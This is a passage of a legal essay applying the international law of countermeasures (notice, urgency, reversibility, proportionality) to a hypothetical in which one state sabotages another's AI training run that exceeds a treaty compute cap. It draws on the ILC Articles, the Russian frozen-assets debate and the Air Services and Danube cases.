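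How these duties would apply to A depends on the operation. If A wrecks the run in a single act, there may be nothing left to suspend or terminate, and the question becomes whether B can recover what it lost. If the operation disables the laboratory's machines only while it is in place, A can switch it off.

A could do that in secret. Suppose B abandons the run on day 70 because it has lost patience with its equipment. A sees this and quietly stops interfering, although B still owes reparation for exceeding the cap. On the Appellate Body's reading, A could have kept the machines blocked until B made reparation as well, and B would not have known that anyone was waiting for it. A rule that normally rewards full compliance would then let A continue a hidden countermeasure indefinitely, because A had never told B what full compliance required.

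B also could not hold A to its duties. To demand suspension under Article 52(3), B has to know that a countermeasure is in force and who is taking it. If A and B were already in court over the treaty, A could continue its operation while telling the judges that it had taken no measures, and B would have no reason to ask for an order against A. If A did end the operation, B could not verify that, and might blame A for every later fault in its computers.

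A private message like the one on day 62 would solve most of these problems if it told B what would end the measure and gave B a way to reply.

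## Whether urgency justifies surprise

A private message on day 62 would reach B after the damage was done. Article 52(2) is the only provision in the ILC Articles that expressly lets an injured state act first and give notice later. That state may take "such urgent countermeasures as are necessary to preserve its rights", "notwithstanding paragraph 1 (b)". A can defend its silence without a new exception for secrecy only if its operation fits those words.

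### What the words cover

The clause names only paragraph 1(b), so as written, the duty in paragraph 1(a) to make a demand applies even in an emergency. The Commission's commentary in *Countermeasures* supports this reading. Its example is a state that "refuses to cease" its wrongful act, which implies that the state has already been asked to stop. A few governments would also waive the demand in urgent cases, but the Commission's text does not go that far.

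Article 52(2) lets an injured state take urgent countermeasures without notice, but it must still make a demand first. Because a demand already puts the other state on its guard, the exception may look useless. It makes more sense in the disputes the Commission had in mind, where governments have usually negotiated at length before either considers countermeasures. The responsible state then knows about the complaint, but not whether or when the injured state will act.

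Under the commentary, urgency depends on how fast the responsible state could "immunize itself from countermeasures", as in the example of the emptied bank account, and not on the gravity of the wrong or the number of days left. A's case is therefore urgent if a warning would give B time to make the measure useless. Suspending a trade concession would not be urgent in this sense, however dangerous the model, because B cannot move the concession out of A's reach.

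In Article 52(2), the word "necessary" limits what a state may do without notice. This is separate from the plea of necessity, which a state can make even if nobody has wronged it. The commentary says that countermeasures in general must be "strictly limited to the requirements of the situation". If A could protect its rights with a milder measure, or with one that still works after a warning, it did not need to surprise B with this one.

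According to the commentary, A may protect the rights that the dispute is about, and also its ability to respond with countermeasures at all. In the example, the dispute is about A's right to have B respect the cap, which now means stopping the run. Its right to take countermeasures would be of little use if B could first move everything that A might act against. A cannot use the clause to punish B or to stay ahead of B in AI, because it has no right to either.

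"Preserve" also has a limited meaning. The Statute of the ICJ uses it for the Court's temporary orders, which are meant to keep a judgment from becoming pointless without deciding the dispute in advance.

### From interim measures to urgent countermeasures

The link with court orders was more obvious in the earlier drafts. Article 48 of the 1996 draft limited its "interim measures of protection" to those necessary to preserve the injured state's rights, and courts use much the same phrase for their temporary orders.

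The Commission's draft of 2000 called these measures "provisional and urgent countermeasures". The injured state could take them without notice and keep them in place during talks. It had to hold back any other countermeasure while the two sides were negotiating in good faith, but could use the full range if the talks failed.

If the governments that denied any duty to hold off countermeasures during talks were right, a special class of measures allowed during talks was unnecessary. These measures were also hard to distinguish from other countermeasures, since a government may freeze the same bank account to keep the money within reach or to put pressure on its owner. Some governments, including Britain and the United States, went further and wanted to delete the whole chapter on countermeasures and expand the short article that recognises countermeasures as an excuse (Crawford 2001, *Fourth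 report on State responsibility*).

The Commission kept the chapter on countermeasures, but in 2001 it dropped the ban on taking full countermeasures while negotiations were under way. It also removed the word "provisional" from the clause on urgent countermeasures, giving that clause its current wording.

### Whether the clause covers only holding measures

The 2000 draft said "provisional and urgent" and the final text says only "urgent", so A could argue that a state may now take any urgent countermeasure without notice, including a destructive one. The commentary does not expressly rule this out. It says that temporary stay orders, temporary asset freezes and "similar measures" could qualify, depending on the circumstances, so the list is not closed.

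Once full countermeasures no longer had to wait for the end of talks, the Commission had no reason to keep a separate provisional class. Nothing suggests that it meant to let states do irreparable damage without notice. Both of the Commission's examples are temporary measures that leave the property intact. A state whose account is frozen by mistake can get its money back once it has explained the mistake.

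The best reason to read the clause on urgent countermeasures narrowly is that the injured state may be wrong about the facts. A state that only preserves the status quo can hear the other side later, while the answer can still affect the outcome. But if A destroys B's training run and B proves a week later that A misread its own intelligence, A cannot restore the run.

Suppose A blocks the laboratory's computers for ten days from day 60, without damaging any data. If B keeps paying for the idle machines, it loses up to $100 million, but it keeps the partly trained model on which it has already spent $600 million. A can plausibly say that, while the two governments talked, it was preserving its right to have the run stop. If A instead destroys the model and every copy, it has settled the matter by itself.

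So even if Article 52(2) is not formally limited to holding measures, it will rarely excuse anything more. Destruction was not necessary if a pause would have been enough. Otherwise, A can still argue that only destruction could protect its right, but it would then be enforcing that right, which is hard to describe as "preserving" it. A could defend an unannounced pause under Article 52(2), provided it had made its demand, but would have a much weaker defence for unannounced destruction.

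### The best case for surprise

A's best argument is that a checkpoint resembles money in a bank. It is valuable, B can copy it quickly, and A loses its leverage over B once the copy is somewhere safe. The Commission objected that notice "might frustrate its own purpose", and a warning might do so here by giving B time to store a copy on machines in a neighbouring country, where A could not reach it without risking a breach of its duties to that country. The Commission was thinking of bank deposits because they were the obvious asset to move in 2001, but its reasoning is not limited to money.

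Once the run is complete on day 100, A can claim only reparation. It might demand that B delete the model, but it would have trouble checking that B had deleted every copy. If a warning lets B finish the run, A may lose the part of its right that mattered most.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. In the Commission's example, the money is in the injured state's own banks, so that state can freeze it on its own territory and under its own laws. B's checkpoints are in B, where A has no existing control over them to lose, so a warning would only make it harder for A to intrude.

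A also has no right to succeed with its preferred countermeasure. If B can protect itself against sabotage but not against the loss of a trade concession, A can warn B and still have its right to take countermeasures. If A replies that withdrawing the concession would work too slowly, it has to rely instead on its right to have the run stopped, and show that no measure taken after a warning could have protected that right.

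Copying a checkpoint protects the work B has done, but to finish the run B still needs a very large number of working chips for the remaining 40 days. B's copies defeat an operation meant to destroy the model, but not one meant only to block the computers. The copying argument is therefore strongest for destructive operations, which the clause covers least.

If warned, B could also strengthen its defences, which might defeat a pause as well. This part of A's case is sound and is the closest parallel to the emptied bank account. It justifies keeping the decision and the timing secret, as Article 52(2) allows, but not hiding the complaint.

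### How fast a demand can arrive

The Commission referred to "modern conditions of communications" when it explained why a state might need to act without notice. Those conditions also let a government make a demand within minutes. A private, spoken demand is enough, so A needs only to reach an official in B who can pass it to someone with the power to stop the run.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a direct line for AI incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet on Xi Jinping's state visit, announced a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that China's State Council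 confirmed the agreement in almost the same words, with "AI" in place of "SI".

Neither sentence defines an incident. Days before the announcement, Lim and Kok (2026) described in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A secret run above a treaty cap might be such an incident. After the announcement, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other.

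Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in New York on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the channel would carry alerts about serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what a government would have to report, or what should happen after an alert.

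Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. A state could base a demand on these guardrails only if the two governments made them binding and precise.

According to EconoTimes' account of Bessent's remarks, each government would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its own models. A demand, by contrast, accuses the other government of a breach. The published wording does not forbid sending a demand through the channel, but the official who answers may have no authority to deal with it. An embassy or a call between ministers would work just as well.

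If A and B had such a channel, A could hardly claim that it had no time to make a demand. It could still claim that a demand would ruin the operation, since a faster message would also warn B sooner. Governments often use the word "urgent" for both claims.

A court could also act quickly if the treaty gave it jurisdiction. In the *LaGrand* case in 1999, Germany applied to the ICJ, and a day later the court ordered the United States to halt an execution, although Arizona carried it out anyway. An application to the ICJ would have the same drawback for A as a demand, because B would learn of it.

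### Day 60, day 99 and a long wait

**A learns of the run on day 60.** A has 40 days left, which is enough time to make a demand and wait for an answer. Waiting two days lets B do another $20 million of computing but leaves 38 days in which a pause would still matter. A can fairly say that B might use those two days to strengthen its defences, so A need not announce that it has decided to act. It could make the demand, set a short deadline, and block the computers without further notice if B refuses or stalls. Article 52(2) fits that sequence well, but it does not fit an operation on day 61 against a government that A has not contacted.

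**A learns of the run on day 99.** B has spent $990 million and needs one more day. A has no time for negotiations, and even a few hours' delay could let B finish. This is the strongest case for dropping notice, but A can still telephone a demand and give B an hour to answer. An hour would be little time to respond in an ordinary dispute, but it might be reasonable when the run will end the next day.

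On day 99, a pause achieves very little, because the latest checkpoint already contains nearly all of the training and B may be able to use it almost as it is. To keep B from having the model, A would have to destroy the checkpoints, and Article 52(2) offers little support for doing that without notice. As the deadline approaches, A's claim of urgency gets stronger, but a holding measure preserves less of its right.

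Suppose A discovered the run on day 10, the run passed the cap on day 40, and A watched in silence until day 99, when it said there was no time left to give notice. A had no breach to complain of before day 40, but it then had 59 days to make a demand.

Article 52(2) has no rule for urgency that a state creates itself. Article 25 expressly bars a state from pleading necessity if it has "contributed to the situation of necessity". In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ held that this would have barred Hungary's plea, since Hungary had helped to bring the situation about "by act or omission". If the same principle applies to urgent countermeasures, A's silence from day 40 counts against A.

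The analogy is imperfect because a plea of necessity may sacrifice the rights of a state that has done nothing wrong, whereas B caused this dispute by breaking the treaty. Even for necessity, Crawford records a British proposal for a narrower bar, under which only a state's own wrongful conduct would have excluded its plea, and A did nothing wrongful by keeping quiet.

A judge could reach much the same result without the analogy, by relying on the word "necessary". A had nearly two months to make a demand, give notice and take an ordinary countermeasure. Surprise became necessary on day 99 only because A had chosen to do none of these things. Waiting also increased the computing B would lose if the run were destroyed, from $400 million on day 40 to $990 million on day 99. If A's records showed that it waited in order to increase that loss, they would be evidence that it wanted to punish B.

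Some delay is excusable, because A acts at its own risk and is right to check its facts first. But A could ask B about the run while checking. Asking would breach no obligation, even if A's suspicion were mistaken, and B's answer might settle the matter. A's case would be weaker if it had kept quiet to protect an intelligence source, because that is a reason for secrecy unrelated to urgency.

### What A owes B after a surprise

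The commentary says that a state may take urgent countermeasures "even before any notification" of its intention. "Before" implies that notification will follow. The reason for silence also ends once the measure is in place, because B can no longer evade it. Article 52(2) sets no deadline for late notice, but if A blocks the computers at noon, it is hard to see what right A would preserve by waiting until the next day to tell B.

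In the late notice, A should state that it is responsible for the pause, which breach it is responding to, and what B has to do to end it. A should also make the offer to negotiate that it left out earlier. It may continue the pause during the talks. But if A wants to go beyond what the emergency required, it can no longer rely on Article 52(2) to justify not telling B about the new measure.

Late notice also reduces the danger of a mistake by B. EconoTimes cites a warning by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for AI incidents, the United States and China might misread a technical event as an attack. If A does not acknowledge its sabotage, B may also make the opposite error and treat an attack as a technical event. If B then reported the unexplained computer failure to A through an incident channel meant to prevent misunderstandings,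 A would have to admit the sabotage or mislead B.

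## Whether damage to a training run can be reversed

If A tells B soon after the operation what would end it, B will want to know what it would get back by complying. A can unblock the laboratory's computers if it has only blocked them, but it cannot return a model it has destroyed, so B then has less reason to comply. Paragraphs 2 and 3 of Article 49 address this difference, but lawyers disagree about how much those paragraphs require.

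### What the two paragraphs require

Article 49(2) limits a countermeasure to the non-performance of obligations "for the time being". The commentary in *Countermeasures* explains that the aim is to restore legality between the two states, and that a countermeasure should not create "new situations which cannot be rectified" whatever the responsible state does next. Dias adds that a countermeasure may last as long as its purpose requires, but may not be permanent.

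Under Article 49(3), the injured state must act, "as far as possible", in a way that will "permit the resumption of performance of the obligations in question". The Commission took the idea from Article 72(2) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state that suspends a treaty must do nothing in the meantime that would keep the treaty from coming back into force. For example, a state that shares a canal with another under a treaty might suspend the treaty and close its sluices, but filling in the canal would leave the treaty with nothing to govern.

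The Commission accepted that some countermeasures cannot be undone. It gave the example of a state that, as a countermeasure, withholds notice it owes another state about a planned activity. Notice is useless once the activity has gone ahead. The commentary does not treat such a measure as unlawful just because it is irreversible, but it warns that irreparable damage "could amount to punishment".

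Dias, citing Federica Paddeu, says that an injured state with a reversible measure available need not choose the most reversible one. State A could therefore block State B's computers for thirty days when ten might have been enough, without breaching Article 49(3). The extra twenty days would be a question of proportionality.

### The Court's remark in the Danube case

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the ICJ found Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube disproportionate. The Court said it therefore did not need to rule on another condition, that a countermeasure must aim to induce compliance "and that the measure must therefore be reversible". This remark did not affect the outcome, so it is weaker authority than a ruling. It is also stricter than the text the Commission adopted four years later, which includes the qualifier "as far as possible".

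The Court's word "therefore" shows that it derives reversibility from the purpose of inducing compliance, since a state has little reason to comply if compliance brings it no relief. A practical test is therefore what the injured state could restore when the other state complied.

At least two judges thought that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to divert the river. In an individual opinion (ICJ, 1997), one of them called the diversion a temporary solution that could be reversed as soon as Hungary resumed compliance with the treaty. In another ICJ opinion, a second judge defended the diversion as a countermeasure and noted Slovakia's view that it was temporary and reversible.

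The first judge relied on a report by independent experts to show that the diversion was temporary. This suggests that the judge cared about physical effects as well as legal duties, because experts can help show whether a river can be restored but aren't needed to show that a government can start obeying a treaty again. The Court as a whole never addressed the point.

### Two readings of the duty

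On one reading, it is enough that the injured state can resume performing its own obligation. The comparison with suspended treaties supports this, as does the wording of paragraph 3, which refers only to "the resumption of performance". A's obligation is to stay out of B's affairs and computers. If A destroys the run on day 61, it can resume complying with that obligation on day 62. B's loss would still matter, but only in assessing proportionality.

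This reading works well for duties to do something. If a state stops letting another's aircraft land and later lets them land again, the airline gets its route back, so resuming performance also undoes most of the harm. The reading works badly for duties not to interfere with something, because a state can always resume compliance, however much it has destroyed. A could erase ten years of B's research records and meet the requirement by stopping. A single destructive act would fail the requirement only if it destroyed the very thing the obligation was about, such as an archive that A had promised to return.

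The other reading is that it must also be possible to undo the effects on the target. The Commission writes in its introduction to the countermeasures articles that measures must be, as far as possible, "reversible in their effects". The same sentence continues "in terms of future legal relations between the two States", so it gives some support to both readings. The commentary's other warnings favour the second reading more clearly. It is hard to see why the Commission would worry about irreparable damage to the responsible state if it only required that the injured state be able to resume its own duties.

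The second reading cannot mean that the target must recover every loss. Dias points out that when a state suspends aviation or investment obligations, the other side may permanently lose revenue or reputation. If such losses made a countermeasure unlawful, hardly any traditional countermeasure would be lawful.

The second reading seems better, as long as it distinguishes the thing withheld from the losses its owner suffers in the meantime. A state that freezes a bank account has to be able to release the money, but it does not have to compensate the owner for every deal missed while the account was frozen. The first reading would do little for A anyway, because even if destroying the run satisfied paragraph 3, B could cite the irreparable damage as evidence that A meant to punish it, which paragraph 1 forbids.

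### Russia's frozen central bank assets

Governments and lawyers have debated reversibility most extensively over Russia's frozen central bank assets. EU countries immobilised about €210 billion of these assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to The Straits Times' *Four EU countries seek to reopen debate on Russian frozen assets* (2026). Some €185 billion of this is at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for other institutions. Russia still owns the frozen assets but cannot use them. Many supporters of Ukraine want to spend them on its defence or reconstruction, but confiscating them would deprive Russia of them permanently.

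Most of the states holding the money are not injured states in the ordinary sense, so they also need a right to take countermeasures, and Article 54 leaves open whether they have one. But the argument about reversibility would be much the same if Ukraine held the money itself.

Dias lists Menno Kamminga, a Dutch international lawyer who wrote about the assets in 2023, among those who object that confiscation is too final to be a lawful countermeasure. She replies that seizure need not be permanent, because the state that took the money could revoke it and repay the same amount once Russia complied. She cites a 2024 study that Philippa Webb, a professor of international law, wrote for the European Parliament's research service, and an article that James Crawford published in 1994, before he became special rapporteur. Her footnotes cite another scholar, Evan Criddle, for both positions.

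On the first reading of paragraph 3, confiscation poses little problem, because the confiscating state can go back to respecting Russia's property the next day. On the second, Russia has to be able to recover its money, and the dispute is about whether repayment is enough. In principle it is, since one euro is as good as another. That is less convincing in practice if the money has gone to Ukraine and a parliament would later have to find €185 billion for Russia. Dias herself says that a state could reverse a seizure "at least in theory".

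She also explains that governments are tempted by measures that are hard to reverse because they can put more pressure on the other state, and may therefore work better. But such measures are less likely to restore the earlier relationship and "could easily amount to punishment", so she advises caution in each case.

A different answer is that Russia need never get the money back, because it owes Ukraine more than that. Firestone (2026) argues in *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* that the only legal way to take Russia's money is a transfer that pays down the reparations it owes. He says the cash that sanctions have generated is different because it does not belong to Russia at all. Crediting the transfer against the debt would make it look less like punishment, but other states would still have performed Russia's duty for it, which is Paddeu's objection to direct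 action.

### What governments had decided by late 2026

In 2025 the European Commission proposed to use the cash for a loan to Ukraine of up to €165 billion, which Ukraine would repay only after Russia had paid reparations. In principle, Russia could still have recovered its money by paying what it owed. Belgium objected because it wanted stronger guarantees that it would not face Russian lawsuits and damages claims alone.

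A more durable freeze was central to this plan. In December 2025, while governments were still negotiating over the loan, the EU immobilised the assets indefinitely under a provision for economic emergencies, partly because governments feared that the United States might seek control of the funds (Liboreiro, 2025). The Kyiv Independent's *EU indefinitely freezes Russian assets* reports that Russia's central bank announced it had sued Euroclear. An indefinite freeze can still be temporary in the sense of Article 49, because it can end when Russia pays.

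Belgium did not give way, and later that month EU leaders, meeting as the European Council, dropped the plan and agreed instead to lend Ukraine €90 billion that the EU would borrow on the markets. In their conclusions, they said that Ukraine would repay the loan only once it received reparations. Until then the assets would stay frozen, and the EU reserved "its right to make use of them to repay the loan", in accordance with international law.

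The arrangement held through 2026, although in August the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden asked the EU to reconsider it. The Polish foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, argued that Russia would not get the money back until it paid reparations, so it was better to spend it on defending Ukraine now. Belgium had not changed its position. Zoria (2026), in *Belgium points Ukraine to next year's European loan*, reported in September that earnings from the assets were supporting an earlier loan, while the assets themselves remained untouched.

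On 18 November the Commission proposed borrowing up to another €45 billion for Ukraine (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall in 2027*, 2026). The same day, the EU's ambassador in Kyiv, Katarína Mathernová, said that bringing Russia's frozen assets into the talks on the EU's next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible" (Shandra, *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table*, 2026).

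After nearly five years, the EU has spent earnings from the assets but not the assets themselves. This is weaker evidence for a legal rule than it looks, because Belgium said it objected on the ground that it might have to pay, and the four governments that wanted to go further evidently did not think the law ruled out every use of the money. Still, money is the easiest thing to give back, and governments have been very reluctant to take it even from a state that invaded its neighbour. A government that destroyed a model over a breached computing cap would have a harder case to make, because it could not return the model out of its budget as it could return money.

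### How large runs save and recover their work

The damage an operation does depends partly on what the laboratory has saved. Large training runs are often interrupted even without sabotage. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described a 54-day period on thousands of chips during which training stopped 466 times. Of these stops, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. The chips still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, because the system could usually restart from a recent checkpoint with little human intervention.

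Faults that do not stop the run are harder to deal with. In its 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google said it expected hardware to corrupt data silently every week or two at this scale. Its engineers developed ways to detect such errors and kept extra copies of the model in the chips' memory to recover quickly from ordinary failures.

If B's laboratory works in a similar way, it would already be used to brief interruptions. Suppose it saves a checkpoint every hour. It would then lose at most an hour of computing in a crash, or about $417,000 at $10 million a day. An operation of that size is almost entirely reversible, but it is also unlikely to change anyone's mind in B.

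### From a pause to ruined machines

The table compares six possible effects on B's run, starting on day 61. The figures assume that B keeps paying $10 million a day while its machines are idle.

| Effect on the run | What A can give back | B's loss in money | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause of 10 days | The use of the machines | $100 million | 10 days |
| A lockout that A lifts after 30 days | The machines and the model | $300 million | 30 days |
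| Loss of the last day's work | Nothing, but B can redo it | $10 million | 1 day |
| Loss of every checkpoint | Nothing | $600 million | 60 days |
| Hidden corruption, found on day 100 | Information about which copies are sound | $400 million to $1 billion | 40 to 100 days |
| Ruined hardware | Nothing, but B may be able to buy more | The price of the machines, plus the idle time | Until B replaces them |

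The money does not track reversibility. Losing a day's work costs B a tenth as much as a ten-day pause, yet A can end the pause and cannot return the work. And if A kept the lockout in place for 60 days, B would lose $600 million and 60 days, exactly as if A had wiped out every checkpoint. The difference is that B could end the lockout on any of those days by complying, so each further day's loss is partly the result of its own refusal. The destruction of the checkpoints imposes the whole loss at once, and B can do nothing to reduce it. (This assumes that B knows about the lockout and what would lift it.)

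**A pause or a lockout** therefore fits Article 49 best. With a pause, the machines stop and later resume from where they were. A lockout also keeps B from using the model it has trained so far, which makes it the stronger measure and the closest to a frozen bank account. But if the release fails, or A loses the means to carry it out, the lockout amounts to destruction, whatever A intended, so A would have to be confident before acting that it could restore B's access.

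**The loss of recent work** is permanent in that A cannot return it, but B can repeat the computation from the last good checkpoint. A day's work is a modest loss, and a court might reasonably regard it as one of the side effects that countermeasures always have. Repeating a week's work would cost $70 million. At some point the loss becomes too large to treat as a side effect, but no legal authority establishes where that point is.

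Losing every checkpoint is much harder to defend. If B restarted the same run immediately, it would finish on day 160 instead of day 100, at a total cost of $1.6 billion instead of $1 billion. But B has no right to repeat a run that exceeds the cap, and A might argue that it owes B nothing for the loss of a model that B should never have trained.

That is only partly true. Suppose the run passed the cap on day 40, as in the earlier case in which A waited too long. By then B had spent $400 million on computation within the cap, and it could have complied with the treaty by returning to its day-40 checkpoint and deleting everything later. An operation that destroys every copy also destroys this lawful work and removes B's simplest way to comply. To recover the model as it stood on day 40, B would need another 40 days and $400 million.

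An operation that erased only the last 20 days of work, worth $200 million, would be easier to justify, because A could argue that B had lost nothing it was entitled to keep. But A would still have carried out B's duty for it, and the operation would need to be very precise. The experts at the Lieber Institute's 2025 workshop thought that the effects of sabotaging an AI system could be hard to foresee, so A might not be able to count on sparing the earlier checkpoint.

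Whether **hidden corruption** can be reversed depends on what A tells B, and if A says nothing, its silence causes most of the damage. If the model starts to go wrong on day 61 and A tells B at the end of day 62, B can return to its day 60 checkpoint and lose only two days and $20 million. If A says nothing and B discovers the problem on day 100, B loses 40 days and $400 million. If B cannot tell when the corruption began, it may have to distrust every checkpoint and start again, losing the whole $1 billion.

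B may also never discover the corruption. B would then use the model, or let others use it, and the errors could do harm that nobody traces to A. In this respect, hidden corruption is worse than the loss of every checkpoint, because B would know that the checkpoints were gone.

**Ruined hardware** may leave the model intact if B has kept copies elsewhere. B then keeps the results of its $600 million of computing and can resume once it has new machines. Money can repair much of this damage, unless other countries refuse to sell B the chips. The main objection is that physical destruction on this scale, like Stuxnet's wrecking of centrifuges, may well be a use of force. A use of force cannot be a lawful countermeasure, even if the saboteur offers to pay for new machines.

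### Time that nobody can give back

Every effect in the table delays B. Suppose that B's laboratory is 30 days ahead of its closest competitor. A ten-day pause would reduce that lead to 20 days, and losing 60 days of work would put the laboratory 30 days behind. If A then paid B $600 million, B's laboratory would still be behind. A could restore B's position only by delaying its own laboratories for as long as it had delayed B's, and it could not delay a competitor in a third country.

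Lost time alone should not make a measure irreversible, because then even the shortest pause would fail the test. Suspending landing rights is a standard countermeasure, even though an airline that loses them for a summer cannot get that summer back. B also had no right to spend the lost time on that run while it was above the cap. B's better complaint is that its machines could have been doing lawful work instead.

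The complaint is much stronger when the lost time has already been spent. A pause delays what B does next, and B can shorten it by complying. If A destroys the checkpoints, B loses 60 days of training it has already done, 40 of them lawfully, and no concession by B can reduce that loss.

### When A has no reversible option

A may reply that it has no choice. Under the commentary, an injured state should prefer a reversible measure only among those that are "lawful and effective". A could argue that a laboratory used to recovering from several failures a day would easily recover from any mild interference, so only the loss of the model would be effective.

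This argument is partly right, because checkpoints make small disruptions reversible and, for the same reason, nearly useless as pressure. But it assumes that A has to choose between a brief disruption and permanent loss. If A can maintain a lockout, it can stop the run for as long as B refuses to comply, even if the laboratory can recover its data. To justify permanent loss, A would have to show that it could not maintain a lockout.

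A would also have to explain why freezing assets or suspending a trade concession, both of which it could later reverse, would not work. The comparison in the commentary covers all the countermeasures open to the injured state, so A cannot consider only cyber operations and then argue that only a destructive one was effective. If A had good evidence that no reversible measure would stop the run in time, the words "as far as possible" might excuse it from choosing one. A would still have to show that it was trying to make B comply, which is difficult when B has nothing left to recover.

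## How tribunals have measured proportionality

A lockout that A can lift at any time may still harm B more than the law allows. Article 51 requires the response to be commensurate with the injury, but it doesn't say how to compare them. Tribunals have had to work that out case by case, and they have decided few cases. This may be partly because governments rarely call their measures countermeasures, as Dias notes. The Commission relied mainly on two decisions, one about an airline route and one about a river.

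### The Air Services arbitration

Under a 1946 agreement and later notes, France let American airlines fly from the US West Coast to Paris by way of London. In February 1978 Pan Am, which had last used the route in 1975, told the French aviation authority that it would resume service on 1 May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would cross the Atlantic in a Boeing 747 and switch in London to a smaller Boeing 727, which airlines call a change of gauge. France refused permission because the agreement provided for changes of gauge only in France and the United States, and this one would be in Britain.

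Pan Am flew anyway. On the first two days, French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport, and the captain had to fly back to London with everyone still on board. Pan Am's flights then stopped.

The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day, provided that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. It also prepared to retaliate. On 31 May its Civil Aeronautics Board ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal, starting on 12 July and for as long as France kept Pan Am out.

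The United States' suspension of the Los Angeles flights never took effect. On 11 July the two governments signed an arbitration agreement that let Pan Am make 95 flights each way while the case was pending and required the Board to withdraw its orders. The full award, in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), shows that the arbitrators were judging a measure the United States had ordered but not carried out, so they had to consider what the French airlines would have lost. The Commission's commentary, however, says that the United States suspended the flights "altogether".

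The arbitrators said that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence with the alleged breach", a rule both governments accepted. Air France stood to lose half as many flights as Pan Am, but probably more money. *United States Anti-Dumping Act of 1916*, an analysis of a later trade arbitration, reports that France argued its losses would be greater. The Commission also thought the American measure "rather more severe" in its economic effect.

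The arbitrators thought they had to compare losses and also weigh the principle at stake, namely whether France could forbid changes of gauge in third countries. The United States had built its air transport policy on agreements with many other governments, so the answer mattered well beyond one route. Taking this into account, they found that the American measures "do not appear to be clearly disproportionate". They admitted that neither side had given them enough evidence to prove or disprove proportionality in these terms, and that they had to rely on "a very approximative appreciation".

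Paul Reuter, the arbitrator named for France, thought one could have "serious doubts" about whether the American measures were proportionate. He believed the real dispute was wider than the questions the governments had submitted, so the arbitrators lacked the facts to judge the response to it. He agreed that principles count, but wanted to weigh a principle by its probable effects. He still joined the others in finding that the United States had been entitled to act, and dissented only on the meaning of the 1946 agreement.

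Reuter's suggestion would be a useful check, because there is no obvious way to measure a principle's importance and a government can invoke one to make a small loss look large. A could say that the treaty cap matters more than any single run, but under Reuter's approach it would have to explain what would probably follow if B's breach went unanswered.

The award is famous, but its answer about the American response was only advisory. The two governments had agreed to be bound only by the ruling on Pan Am's route. The arbitrators urged "great moderation" and called countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". In 1997 the ICJ cited the award despite its limited formal authority, when it had to judge a far larger countermeasure.

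### The diversion of the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. A dam at Dunakiliti in Hungary would send water into a canal on the Czechoslovak side, where it would drive a power station at Gabčíkovo. A second, smaller power station would stand downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. The two states would finance and operate the whole system on an equal footing.

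The project met intense criticism in Hungary. In 1989 the government suspended work at Nagymaros and then at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros for good. Czechoslovakia, which had by then invested heavily, repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. Hungary refused but offered compensation.

Czechoslovakia responded with Variant C, its own dam on its territory, about ten kilometres upstream of Dunakiliti. Construction began in November 1991. The International Court of Justice (1997) described how, over a few days in late October 1992, Czechoslovakia laid a bridge of river barges across the Danube, threw large stones into the riverbed and reinforced them with concrete. Between 80 and 90 per cent of the river's water then went into the canal.

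Slovakia, which took over the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, argued mainly that Variant C was lawful because it came as close to the original project as Hungary's conduct allowed. Its fallback argument was that Variant C was a lawful countermeasure. The judges accepted that Hungary had broken the treaty and that Czechoslovakia would have suffered considerable losses if it had left the works idle, but they rejected both arguments.

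In *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate as a countermeasure. The Court reasoned that Czechoslovakia had taken control of a shared resource on its own and deprived Hungary of its right to "an equitable and reasonable share" of the river's natural resources. It also cited the diversion's continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian land beside the old riverbed. The Court's reasoning on countermeasures is short and contains no sums of money.

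Hungary had a right to a share of the river independently of the 1977 treaty, because every state on a shared river has one. The Court traced this right to a 1929 judgment about the Oder and a UN convention adopted only four months before its own ruling. In the treaty, Hungary had agreed to let the canal take the water, but only as part of a joint operation whose benefits it would share. When it pulled out, it broke its promise to build the dams but kept its "basic right" to the river. Its breach, however serious, could not justify depriving it of its share.

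The judgment leaves some doubt about how broadly this reasoning applies. The Court also objected to "a unilateral diversion of this magnitude", which suggests that a smaller diversion might have been proportionate.

A would therefore have to ask which rights B still has after the breach. By signing the treaty, B gave up the right to exceed the cap but kept the right to use its laboratory for everything else. If A's lockout also stops lawful research on the same machines, B can argue that A has taken away a right that the breach did not affect. The comparison with the Danube is imperfect because the machines belong to B alone and, unlike Czechoslovakia with the water, A would not be using them for its own benefit.

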